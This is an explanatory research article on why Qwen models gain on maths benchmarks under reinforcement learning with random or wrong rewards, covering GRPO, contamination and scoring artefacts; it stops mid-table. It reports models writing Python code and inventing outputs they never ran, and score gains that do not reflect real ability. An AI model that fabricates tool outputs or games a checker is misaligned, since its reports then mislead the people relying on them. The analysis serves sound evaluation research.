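# Spurious rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: why Qwen models improve when the reward is wrong

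## How verifiable rewards train a language model

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one of them. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust it for particular uses, often with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, each response receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

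In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people will prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that network with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open post-training recipe, introduced the term. Its checker gave a fixed reward for a correct response and nothing otherwise, on about 30,000 prompts that mixed school word problems, competition mathematics and instructions that a program can check were followed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other suitable domains, including code with unit tests, formal proofs and games. A fixed checker has no learned errors for the model to exploit, but a wrong response can still pass, such as faulty code when the tests are weak.

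For mathematics, the training data consist of questions and final answers, without worked solutions. The model writes the solutions itself, so information about correctness enters training only through the reward. Many researchers were therefore surprised when *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that some Qwen models improved even when the rewards were random or wrong.

### One training step

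Most studies of the Qwen result use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained. With the settings Shao and colleagues used, each training step works as follows.

1. The training program draws 64 questions.
2. For each question the current model writes 16 complete responses, called rollouts. Sampling is random, so the 16 differ.
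3. An answer extractor finds the final answer in each rollout, usually inside a LaTeX box, the `\boxed{}` command that frames a result on the page. A checker then compares it with the reference answer. Math-Verify, which *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives as an example, is one such rule-based program.
4. The rollout receives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
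5. The program converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the rollout did better or worse than the others for the same question.
6. The program adjusts the network's weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

The 64 questions yield 1,024 rollouts. The program updates the weights after every 128 rollouts, so it makes eight updates before the model writes new ones. Each of the main runs lasted 300 steps and took about a day on eight A100 graphics processors.

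### The GRPO objective

The update in the last step raises the value of a formula. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* gives, it is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\big(L_{i,t}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)\right]$$

where each token contributes

$$L_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

with

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

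Here *q* is the question, *G* the number of rollouts in its group, *oᵢ* the *i*-th rollout, *oᵢ,ₜ* its *t*-th token, *Tᵢ* its length in tokens and *rᵢ* its reward. The symbol θ stands for the network's weights. The two sums average over the rollouts in the group and over the tokens in each rollout. (Some papers leave out the division by length, so that long rollouts count for more.)

The ratio ρ is the probability that the current weights give to a token, divided by the probability that the same token had when the model wrote the rollout. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely. The formula multiplies this ratio by the advantage *A*, so its value rises as the ratio increases if *A* is positive, and as the ratio decreases if *A* is negative.

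The clip term limits how much training can gain from changing any one token's probability. Suppose that ε is 0.2, the value in *Tulu 3*, and that a token had probability 0.50 when the model wrote it. Raising that probability above 0.60 adds nothing further to the formula's value if the rollout has a positive advantage, and neither does lowering it below 0.40 if the advantage is negative. The minimum in the formula makes each limit one-sided. If updates from other rollouts have pushed a token from a rollout with a positive advantage down to 0.35, raising its probability again still increases the formula's value. The limit exists because the rollouts came from an earlier version of the model, and they become a less reliable guide as the weights change.

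At the first update after sampling, the old and current models are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of rollouts, so clipping never affected its training. Shao and colleagues made eight, so clipping can take effect from the second update onward, and they suspect that it contributed to the random-reward result.

The last term, with weight β, penalizes the model for moving away from a frozen reference copy of itself. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *DeepSeekMath* set the weight to 0.04. Shao and colleagues set it to zero, so nothing in their formula keeps the model close to its starting point. They did this partly because the penalty would have made it harder to see what the rewards were doing.

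GRPO simplifies an earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the estimate instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, notes that this saves the memory the additional network would occupy, and that GRPO runs usually take many samples per question because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the rest of its group.

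### A group of 16 rollouts

Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts reach the correct answer. The rewards are four 1s and twelve 0s, with a mean of 0.25. Their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The four positive values and the twelve negative ones add up to zero, as they must in every group. (The calculation divides by 16 inside the standard deviation, the convention that Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write out. Software that divides by 15 gives +1.68 and −0.56.)

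The same arithmetic for other groups shows how the size of the push depends on how rare success is.

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 or 1 | 0 | no update | no update |

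In the last row every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of the advantage is zero for all 16 rollouts. The standard deviation is also zero, and by convention the advantage is then set to zero. These rollouts therefore don't change the weights, except through the KL penalty if the run has one. This happens often enough with real questions that developers plan for it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a buffer that collects only rollouts with a nonzero advantage and delays the update until it is full. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, kept only training questions that a model answered correctly between two and five times out of eight.

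GRPO therefore responds to differences between rewards and ignores their level. Giving every response a reward of 1 has the same effect as giving every response 0. But if a fair coin flip sets each reward, the chance that all 16 responses to a question get the same reward is about 1 in 33,000, so nearly every question leads to some update, though an arbitrary one.

Each token in a rollout also receives the same advantage, so the update raises the probability of everything in a correct solution, including any false starts, needless remarks or program code. Over many rollouts, the irrelevant parts should average out if they appear equally often in correct and incorrect solutions. But a habit that appears more often in correct solutions will become more common, whether or not it helps make them correct.

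### Five rewards

Shao and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the rule that hands out the 1s and 0s. Their comparison uses five rules.

The ground-truth reward is the standard one, which gives 1 for a correct final answer. The majority-vote reward replaces the answer key with the model's own answers. The model answers each question 64 times before training, and its most common answer becomes the fixed label. The incorrect-label reward chooses labels in the same way, but keeps only the questions whose label is wrong and rewards responses that match it. The format reward accepts any response with something inside a LaTeX box, which the standard Qwen2.5-Math prompt already asks for. The random reward ignores the response and gives 1 with a fixed probability, which is one half in the main experiments.

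An invented question shows how much these rules differ. Its correct answer is 12. Of 16 rollouts, 4 give 12, 7 give 10, 3 give other numbers, and 2 run on without boxing an answer. The most common answer among the 64 earlier samples was 10.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Rollouts paid in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Answering 12 | 4 |
| Majority vote | Answering 10, the model's usual answer | 7 |
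| Incorrect label | Answering 10, the model's usual wrong answer | 7 |
| Format | Boxing any answer | 14 |
| Random | Nothing in the response | About 8 |

On this question, the majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards both give the four correct rollouts an advantage of about −0.88, which makes them less likely. The two rewards agree here only because the model's usual answer is wrong. They differ across a full training set, since the majority-vote set also includes every question on which the usual answer is right. The format reward gives the answers 12 and 10 the same advantage, +0.38, and makes only the two rollouts with no box much less likely.

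An incorrect-label reward also differs from an inverted one, which gives credit for every answer except the right one and would credit 12 rollouts in the example. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an inverted reward among its tests. The incorrect-label reward gives credit for only one particular wrong answer, which the model must still work its way to and which may be close to the right one.

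### Tests, years and repeated attempts

Researchers judge the trained models mainly on three sets of competition problems. MATH-500 has 500 problems from a larger collection called MATH, on subjects from algebra to number theory. AMC draws on the American Mathematics Competitions and has 83 problems in the version that Wu and colleagues use. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is harder and has 30 problems for each year. One more correct answer adds 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500, 1.2 on AMC and 3.3 on AIME, so a small change in score can mean less on the smaller sets. For those two sets, Shao and colleagues average over eight attempts at each problem, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from having so few problems.

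The year of an AIME paper matters because a model's training data may contain test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. Competition problems circulate online with full solutions soon after the event. The Qwen team reported AIME 2024 scores when it released Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024, so those problems were already public. According to Shao and colleagues, the 2025 problems date from after the knowledge cutoff of every model they study. The models could therefore have been trained on the 2024 problems, but not on the 2025 problems as published. Yang and colleagues filtered their training data by removing text that shared a run of 13 words or symbols with a test problem, if the two also overlapped heavily as a whole. Researchers disagree about how much test material got past this filter.

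Pass@1 is the share of questions that the model gets right on a single try, and pass@*k* is the share for which at least one of *k* tries is right. A model with a pass@1 of 25% on a problem has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent tries. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the starting model's pass@16 as a plausible ceiling on what it could already do before training. This ceiling is rough because pass@16 counts lucky guesses as successes and can miss rare abilities. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, it will fail all 16 tries about 44% of the time.

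### The models

Qwen is a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with weights that anyone can download. Qwen2.5 is a general-purpose generation of that family. Qwen2.5-Math starts from the Qwen2.5 weights and continues pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical material. Yang and colleagues describe this material as a mixture of web pages, books, exam questions, code, and synthetic problem-answer pairs written by an earlier Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math has versions with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The spurious-reward studies focus mainly on the 7-billion-parameter version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

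The experiments compare Qwen with two other model families. Llama 3 is a general-purpose family from Meta, and the experiments use Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. Its training data are open, so researchers can in principle look up what the model was trained on before reinforcement learning, which they have to infer for Qwen and Llama.

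Most of these models come in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. A base model has only been pretrained, and it continues whatever text it receives. To make an instruction-tuned model, developers train the base model further on examples of requests and good replies, formatted with a fixed dialogue layout called a chat template, and often add reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct has already been trained with GRPO, using a reward that combines a rule-based checker and a learned reward model, so an experiment that starts from it adds RLVR on top of earlier reinforcement learning. Starting from a base model avoids that problem, but Wu and colleagues note that a base model that has never seen the chat template may score below its real ability when a test uses one, and that training can then raise the score simply by getting the model used to the template.

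Researchers in this area mostly used Qwen for practical reasons. In the Qwen team's own tests of base models, with a few worked examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 55.4% on MATH. Llama 3.1 scored 20.3% with 8 billion parameters and 53.8% with 405 billion. A university group could therefore download a small Qwen model that already solved many competition problems and train it in a day on one machine. Starting accuracy matters especially for GRPO, because a model that fails every attempt at a question gets no update from it. Once early papers had used Qwen, later ones used it too to keep their results comparable, and by mid-2025 Shao and colleagues were calling it the "de facto choice" for open RLVR work. As a result, researchers could mistake a peculiarity of Qwen models for a general fact about reinforcement learning.

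### What a higher score can mean

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 4 of 16 tries before training and in 12 of 16 after. Pass@1 on that question has tripled, which could have happened in several ways.

The example suggests that the model now uses an existing skill more reliably, perhaps because it picks a suitable method more often or makes fewer slips. It is unlikely to have learned a new skill, since it could already solve the problem some of the time. Solving questions that the starting model never solved in many tries would be better evidence of a new skill, and solving whole types of such problems would be the best evidence. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of its model's most common answer among *K* samples but did not improve pass@K. The paper concluded that training had made correct responses more likely without adding to the model's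 fundamental abilities. This result came from a single 7-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, so it does not settle what RLVR can do in general.

A third possibility is that the model is recalling answers. If a question and its answer were in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning may have made the model more likely to reproduce the answer, and the text around it can still look like a derivation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes the wider debate as a question of whether better benchmark scores reflect better reasoning or sophisticated pattern matching. Pass@k does little to separate recall from reasoning, because a memorised answer that appears one time in ten counts the same as a solution the model can work out only one time in ten. Problems written after the model was trained are a better test.

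The score can also rise because the model's responses better match the format the scorer expects. If eight of the original 16 rollouts had reached the right number but left it outside the box, a strict extractor would have marked them wrong, and a model that learned only to use the box would go from 4 to 12 without getting any better at mathematics. The *Tulu 3* team found that its models often ignored the requested answer format, and that replacing a single extraction pattern with three alternatives sometimes raised MATH scores by as much as 10 points. The starting score needs the same scrutiny as the final one, because an understated baseline makes any later gain look bigger. For this reason, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies in several reinforcement-learning papers with the figures from official model releases and standardised evaluations.

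These explanations can all be true at once. A rise of 20 points on MATH-500 means that the checker accepts 100 more answers. Some of those may come from steadier reasoning, and others from memorized answers or from putting the final answer in the box where the checker looks for it.

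## What happened when Qwen models were trained on wrong rewards

To start separating better reasoning from recall and tidier answers, Shao and colleagues changed the reward to remove the information that should improve reasoning, kept the other settings the same, and measured how much of the gain remained. They released early results in May 2025 and the full paper in June, and presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. In a February 2026 revision, they kept the headline scores but put more weight on the training algorithm as the explanation.

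### The training recipe

The questions came from DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems with reference answers. The model wrote 16 rollouts per question at a temperature of 1, so the sampling program drew each token with the probability the network gave it. The learning rate, which scales each weight change, stayed at 5 × 10⁻⁷ throughout. Shao and colleagues used neither a KL penalty nor a bonus for varied output. Over 300 steps, each run produced about 307,000 rollouts and updated the weights 2,400 times.

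The incorrect-label run differed from the others in its training questions as well as its reward. It used only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so its training set was smaller than the full set and presumably harder. The random-reward run used the full set and differed only in its reward.

The final score in each run is an average over ten training steps, which evens out some of the fluctuation from step to step, but the starting score is a single measurement. All five gains are calculated from that starting score, so an error in it would make every gain too large or too small by the same amount. It would not change the differences in gain between rewards.

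### Gains on MATH-500

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems correctly. The table gives its accuracy halfway through training and at the end.

| Reward | After 150 steps | After 300 steps | Total gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 |
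| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 |

Every reward produced a large gain. The model solved about 145 more problems than before when trained with ground-truth rewards, and about 107 more when trained with coin flips.

On a test of 500 problems, a score can easily shift by about two points depending on which problems were chosen, so the gap between ground truth and majority vote is too small to show which reward works better. The gap between ground truth and random rewards is 7.7 points, or about 38 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance. Any gain from random rewards is surprising, but Shao and colleagues are somewhat generous in describing this one as nearly matching the ground-truth gain, since it was about three quarters as large.

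### How quickly each reward worked

On the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose clearly within the first 50 steps with every reward. By then the model had seen at most 3,200 questions. Accuracy took longer to reach its final level with the random reward than with the others.

The runs diverged in the second half of training. Those using ground truth, majority vote and incorrect labels had made almost all their gains by step 150. After that, the random-reward run gained about six more points, while the format-reward run lost about eight. The final scores are averaged over ten steps, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not a drop of eight points. Once nearly every response has a box, a format reward provides little further training signal and doesn't keep the model from losing the accuracy it gained earlier.

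The order of the two weakest rewards therefore depends on when training stops. The format reward led the random one by more than six points at step 150 but trailed it by more than seven at step 300. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects newsletter post by co-author Nathan Lambert that accompanied the May 2025 release, reported earlier gains of 24.6 points for ground truth, 23.2 for majority vote, 21.2 for incorrect labels, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random rewards. Each gain differs from the later figure by three to six points, though the broad finding is the same in both sets of results.

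The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 36.2% on MATH-500 and also improved with every reward. With random rewards, its gains appeared only after about 100 steps and reached only 4.9 points on AMC, or about four of the 83 problems. Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in other small models. They conjecture that larger models retain more from pretraining that a spurious reward can bring out, but they compared only a few sizes.

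### Changing the odds of a random reward

In the main random-reward run, each response had a 0.5 probability of being rewarded. Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. MATH-500 accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points at every probability above zero, although the speed varied. Accuracy typically fluctuated for a while before it climbed, and then stayed high.

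When the probability of reward was zero, the score did not change. This result follows from the arithmetic of GRPO, but the run confirms that the score does not drift upward when the model writes answers without learning from them.

In the run that rewarded each rollout with probability 0.001, a group of 16 rollouts would contain a reward only about 1.6% of the time. On average, about one of the 64 questions in a training step would lead to an update, and in more than a third of steps none would. Each update would usually favor one arbitrary rollout strongly and count slightly against the other 15.

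Over 250 steps, this comes to about 250 questions that influenced the weights, compared with about 16,000 under a fair coin, yet the two runs reached similar accuracy. A few hundred arbitrary updates are unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics, even though they added 15 points. It seems more likely that the model already had a more successful way of answering and began to use it more.

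The gain from random rewards could also have been luck in a single run, so Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with several random seeds, the numbers that determine which random choices a run makes. The standard algorithm produced consistent gains across seeds.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found less consistent results. With GRPO or its predecessor PPO, random rewards could considerably raise or lower a model's reasoning performance. With some simpler algorithms, performance stayed flat under random rewards and rose only under ground-truth rewards. The consistent gains that Shao and colleagues saw may therefore depend on the combination of GRPO, its clipping rule and this particular model.

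### Llama, OLMo and the general-purpose Qwen models

Shao and colleagues then applied the same settings and rewards to eight more models. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Four were Llama models, in base and instruction-tuned versions. The last two were OLMo 2 models with 7 billion parameters, a base model and one instruction-tuned through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

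| Model | MATH-500 before RLVR | What the rewards did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | Large gains from most rewards, up to 34.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | Clear gains from all four non-random rewards |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% | Gains of about 7 points from informative rewards, losses of up to 11.5 from others |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0% | A gain of 15.5 points from ground truth, flat or falling otherwise |
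| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 21.4% | A gain from ground truth, losses from format and incorrect-label rewards |

The remaining Llama models also gained little or nothing from spurious rewards. Incorrect labels helped the two general-purpose Qwen models but harmed at least one OLMo model. Shao and colleagues also tried two methods from other groups. One trains a model on its own majority answers to the test questions, and the other trains it on a single example. Both methods worked reliably on Qwen models but often failed on other models.

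Starting ability in mathematics does not explain the Qwen models' improvement well. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 36.2%, almost level with the Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct models at 36.8%. Of the three, only the Qwen model improved with every reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B also improved, from a starting score of only 3.0%.

But the starting scores may not accurately compare the models' mathematical ability. Shao and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-Math models their official instruction, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, but gave the other models only the question. A low score for one of those models could partly reflect answers that the scoring program failed to find.

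The evidence is also narrower than it looks. The main comparison included ten models, counting the two Qwen2.5-Math models, but they come from only three families. Shao and colleagues found that models in the same family mostly behaved alike, and they conjecture that this is because their pretraining data are similar. If so, the experiment is closer to three observations than ten. That is enough to show that a result on Qwen may not carry over to other models, but too little to identify which difference between the families matters.

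Shao and colleagues also trained three models that had already been through reinforcement learning: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Llama model from the *Tulu 3* team. These improved very little with nearly every reward. The two Qwen models barely improved even with ground-truth rewards, and Shao and colleagues suspect that earlier training had already produced whatever gains were available. A lack of improvement could therefore mean that a model has no useful habit for the training to strengthen, or that earlier training has already strengthened it.

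### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

Results on the harder AIME problems were different, and they varied by year. On the 2024 problems, ground-truth rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.3 points, the format reward by 10.3, and the random and incorrect-label rewards by 10.2 each. On the 2025 problems, ground-truth rewards had a clear lead over the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

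Each year's set has only 30 problems, so a gain of 10.2 points means that the model solved about three more problems in an average attempt at the whole set, and a gain of 4.5 points means between one and two more. A change of −0.4 points is about one fewer correct attempt out of 240. Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about two points may mean nothing. Even a ten-point gain could come from a handful of problems that happen to suit the model.

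Even with that caution, the difference between the years is informative. If the spurious rewards had improved the model's general ability to solve competition problems, its scores should have risen somewhat on both the 2024 and 2025 sets. Shao and colleagues speculate that the 2025 problems are less similar to what Qwen learned in pretraining, so drawing out existing knowledge helps less. Another possible explanation is contamination, which could affect only the 2024 problems.

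Difficulty could also play a part. All the models had lower scores and smaller gains on the 2025 problems, and the effect of any habit or trick is harder to see on a harder test. But the ground-truth reward kept a clear advantage over the other rewards on those 30 problems, so they were not simply too hard for training to make a difference.

Most of the other model families hardly improved on AIME with any reward, so they provide little evidence here. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the only non-Qwen model with a notable gain, which came from standard rewards such as ground truth and majority vote.

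### Replication by another group

Wu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the same setup, training three models and testing them on MATH-500. Random and incorrect-label rewards clearly raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but did little for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or made it worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct also improved, but its gains were marginal compared with the base model's, which fits the earlier result for models that have already been through reinforcement learning.

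The replication makes it unlikely that the central result came from one group's mistake. The only spurious rewards it used were random, inverted and incorrect-label rewards, so it did not test the gains from format and majority-vote rewards. It also used the same setup, so any problem in the original choice of prompt or scoring method would affect the replication too.

Wu and colleagues accept that random rewards raise the score in this setup, but they dispute the size of the gain. They found that the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher when they removed the chat template and let the model pick its most probable token at every step. Most of the apparent gain disappeared when measured from that higher score, and training mainly brought the model up to a level it could already reach.

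### What changing the reward can establish

The random reward gives the clearest evidence of the five. It contained no information about which answers were correct, so the 21.4-point gain in that run did not require any. Interconnects notes that it is the only reward in the comparison whose advantages do not depend on anything the model wrote. The format and incorrect-label rewards both still favor responses that arrive at an answer. If many of the wrong labels are close to the right ones, as Shao and colleagues suggest, rewarding answers that match them also rewards a good deal of sound reasoning.

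Ground truth gives a gain of 29.1 points and random rewards give 21.4, but the experiment doesn't show that only the 7.7-point difference comes from knowing the right answers. Two training runs can reach similar scores in different ways. Ground-truth training may have gained most of its 29.1 points by favoring correct solutions, even if random rewards could have produced many of the same points in another way. The AIME 2025 results, and the gains that OLMo made only with ground truth, suggest that the two kinds of training improve scores in ways that differ at least in part.

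The experiment also can't identify what the random rewards changed. They may have made Qwen more likely to write code, reproduce memorized answers, or finish its response and box the result, and the accuracy curves would look much the same in each case. The comparison with Llama and OLMo suggests that the cause is partly something the Qwen models had before RLVR began. But the model families differ in pretraining data, typical behavior and starting scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these.

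In the revised paper, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models and that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". That may well be right, but establishing it requires evidence about how the models' answers changed, in addition to the results of changing the reward.

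## How the models' answers changed during training

Shao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the MATH-500 questions before and after training. The clearest change was in the model's use of code. In the middle of a solution, it often wrote a short Python program followed by the program's supposed output. The model had no Python interpreter to run the program, so it made up the output. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning.

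### A program that never runs

One MATH-500 question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), in simplest radical form. The model substitutes the coordinates into the distance formula, then writes a Python program to do the same calculation. Below the program, the model writes the output as 10.816653826391969, which matches √117 to 14 decimal places. It then returns to algebra and simplifies √117 to 3√13, which is the correct answer.

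Few models can give a program's output this accurately without running it. Lambert reports in Interconnects that OpenAI's o3 model got about eight decimal places right on a similar example without using code, while a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model went wrong at the fourth. But the Qwen model's answer didn't depend on its program. The question didn't ask for a decimal, and the model reached 3√13 through a line of algebra that didn't use the program's output. In another example, about polar coordinates, the model worked out both coordinates first and wrote the program only to confirm them.

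The invented output can also be wrong. Asked for 999 in base six, the model wrote a suitable conversion program but gave its output as 4323 instead of 4343. It wrote similar programs for 1000, 998 and 100 and gave the right outputs. Shao and colleagues then reworded three of these questions as stories about counting objects with only the digits 0 to 5. The model treated each one as a base-six problem but wrote no code. This time it got 999 right, along with 998, but got 100 wrong.

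These examples suggest that the habit depends on a question's wording as well as its mathematics. Shao and colleagues conjecture that, during pretraining, Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw many solutions with code to questions worded like those in MATH. Interconnects suggests that the habit came from synthetic examples that developers produced with working tools, perhaps including MATH questions with the numbers changed. Without Qwen's training data, outside researchers can't confirm either explanation.

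### Which models wrote code

Before training, 325 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 500 answers (65.0%) contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct. The other 175 used only ordinary language and mathematical notation, and a much smaller share of them were correct. The June 2025 paper gives that share as 35.0% in a table and 28.0% in the introduction. The table below uses 28.0% because only that figure fits the overall score of 49.4%, with 198 correct answers with code and 49 without adding up to 247 out of 500.

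| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

Answers that contained code were more likely to be correct than answers without it in the two mathematics models, but less likely in the other two. Four more models never wrote code: Qwen2.5-1.5B, OLMo 2 7B, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

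Some of these comparisons rest on very few answers. OLMo 2 7B SFT wrote ten answers without code and got four right, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote 39 and got 24 right. The experimenters also did not assign which questions the models answered with code, so those questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

Shao and colleagues could not explain why Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B differ sharply despite sharing the same pretraining data. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, 2025) found something similar in a more controlled setting, with models pretrained from scratch on open datasets. Reinforcement learning made one pattern from the pretraining data dominant, and that pattern differed between models of different sizes even when their data was the same. A model family's training data may therefore not be enough to predict which pattern will dominate in a given model.

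### More code, and more correct answers

During training, Shao and colleagues measured accuracy and the share of answers that contained code. With every reward except the random one, this share rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With the random reward, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

Under the ground-truth reward, the share of answers containing code rose early in training and then fell. By step 150 it was 47%, lower than before training, yet accuracy had reached 78.2%. The model had become much better at solving problems in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that correct rewards taught it more than a preference for code.

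Code use and accuracy could rise together without one causing the other, so Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 questions into four groups by whether the model used code before training and whether it used code after 150 steps. Averaged over the five rewards, 58.3% of the net gain in correct answers came from questions on which the model switched from language to code.

That average includes the ground-truth run, and the values it averages vary widely. The counts below are calculated from the group sizes and accuracies that Shao and colleagues report.

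| Reward | Answers with code at step 150 | Net gain in correct answers | Gain from questions that moved to code | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 47% | 144 | 36 | 25% |
| Majority vote | 72% | 135 | 68 | 50% |
| Incorrect label | 86% | 121 | 71 | 59% |
| Format | 93% | 110 | 83 | 75% |
| Random | 82% | 78 | 64 | 82% |

The less a reward depended on the right answer, the more of the gain came from questions where the model switched from language to code. With random rewards, the model got nine fewer answers right on the questions where it used code both before and after training, so its code reasoning had apparently not improved. With ground-truth rewards, the largest share of the gain came from questions it answered in language both before and after training. Accuracy on these questions rose from 28% to 88%, which accounted for 62 of the 144 additional correct answers.

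Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B followed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 78.7% of its average gain coming from questions on which it switched to code. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, used code less after training with ground-truth, majority-vote and even incorrect-label rewards. In the runs that changed its approach, 93.9% of the gain came from questions on which it had stopped using code. Each 7-billion-parameter model shifted toward the kind of answer that had been more accurate for it before training.

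Other studies have found that reinforcement learning often works by changing how frequently a model uses each method. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examined tasks including Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The base model mainly used three reasoning patterns, and training shifted it toward one of the more accurate ones, while the success rate of each pattern often stayed about the same. *Select and Improve* (2026) separates this effect, which it calls strategy selection, from strategy improvement, in which the model gets better at using a method. Its problems required either calculating forward or working backward from a known result. A model that had learned both methods picked between them at random, and reinforcement learning soon taught it which to use for each problem.

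In the random-reward run, the model seems only to have shifted toward using code, while in the ground-truth run it seems to have made that shift and then improved. Rewarding correct answers can favor the more accurate method because that method earns more reward. Random rewards are equally likely for both methods, so the comparison doesn't explain why they would increase the use of code.

Selection doesn't fully explain the group figures either. On questions where the model switched to code, its final accuracy was between 69% and 81%, depending on the reward. That is well above the 60.9% accuracy of code answers before training and, in every run, above the final accuracy on questions where the model used code both before and after training. The questions where it switched were therefore probably easier than average, and the original answers must often have failed for some reason other than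 difficulty.

Answers written without code also improved. In the random-reward run, the model answered 33 questions without code both before and after training, and the number it got right rose from 15 to 31. Code can't have caused this improvement, but the size of the improvement may be misleading because the group is small and the model's behavior after training determined which questions were in it.

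If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had used code in every answer, and its code answers had stayed 60.9% accurate, its overall accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points. Training with the random reward eventually raised it by 21.4 points. The 11.5-point estimate is rough because it assumes that code would work equally well on all the questions, which the group figures make doubtful. Experiments that directly change the amount of code give a better estimate of its effect.

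### Forcing the models to use code

In the simplest of these experiments, Shao and colleagues kept the models' weights unchanged and made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code before | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with forced opening | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 36.2% | 60.4% | +24.2 |
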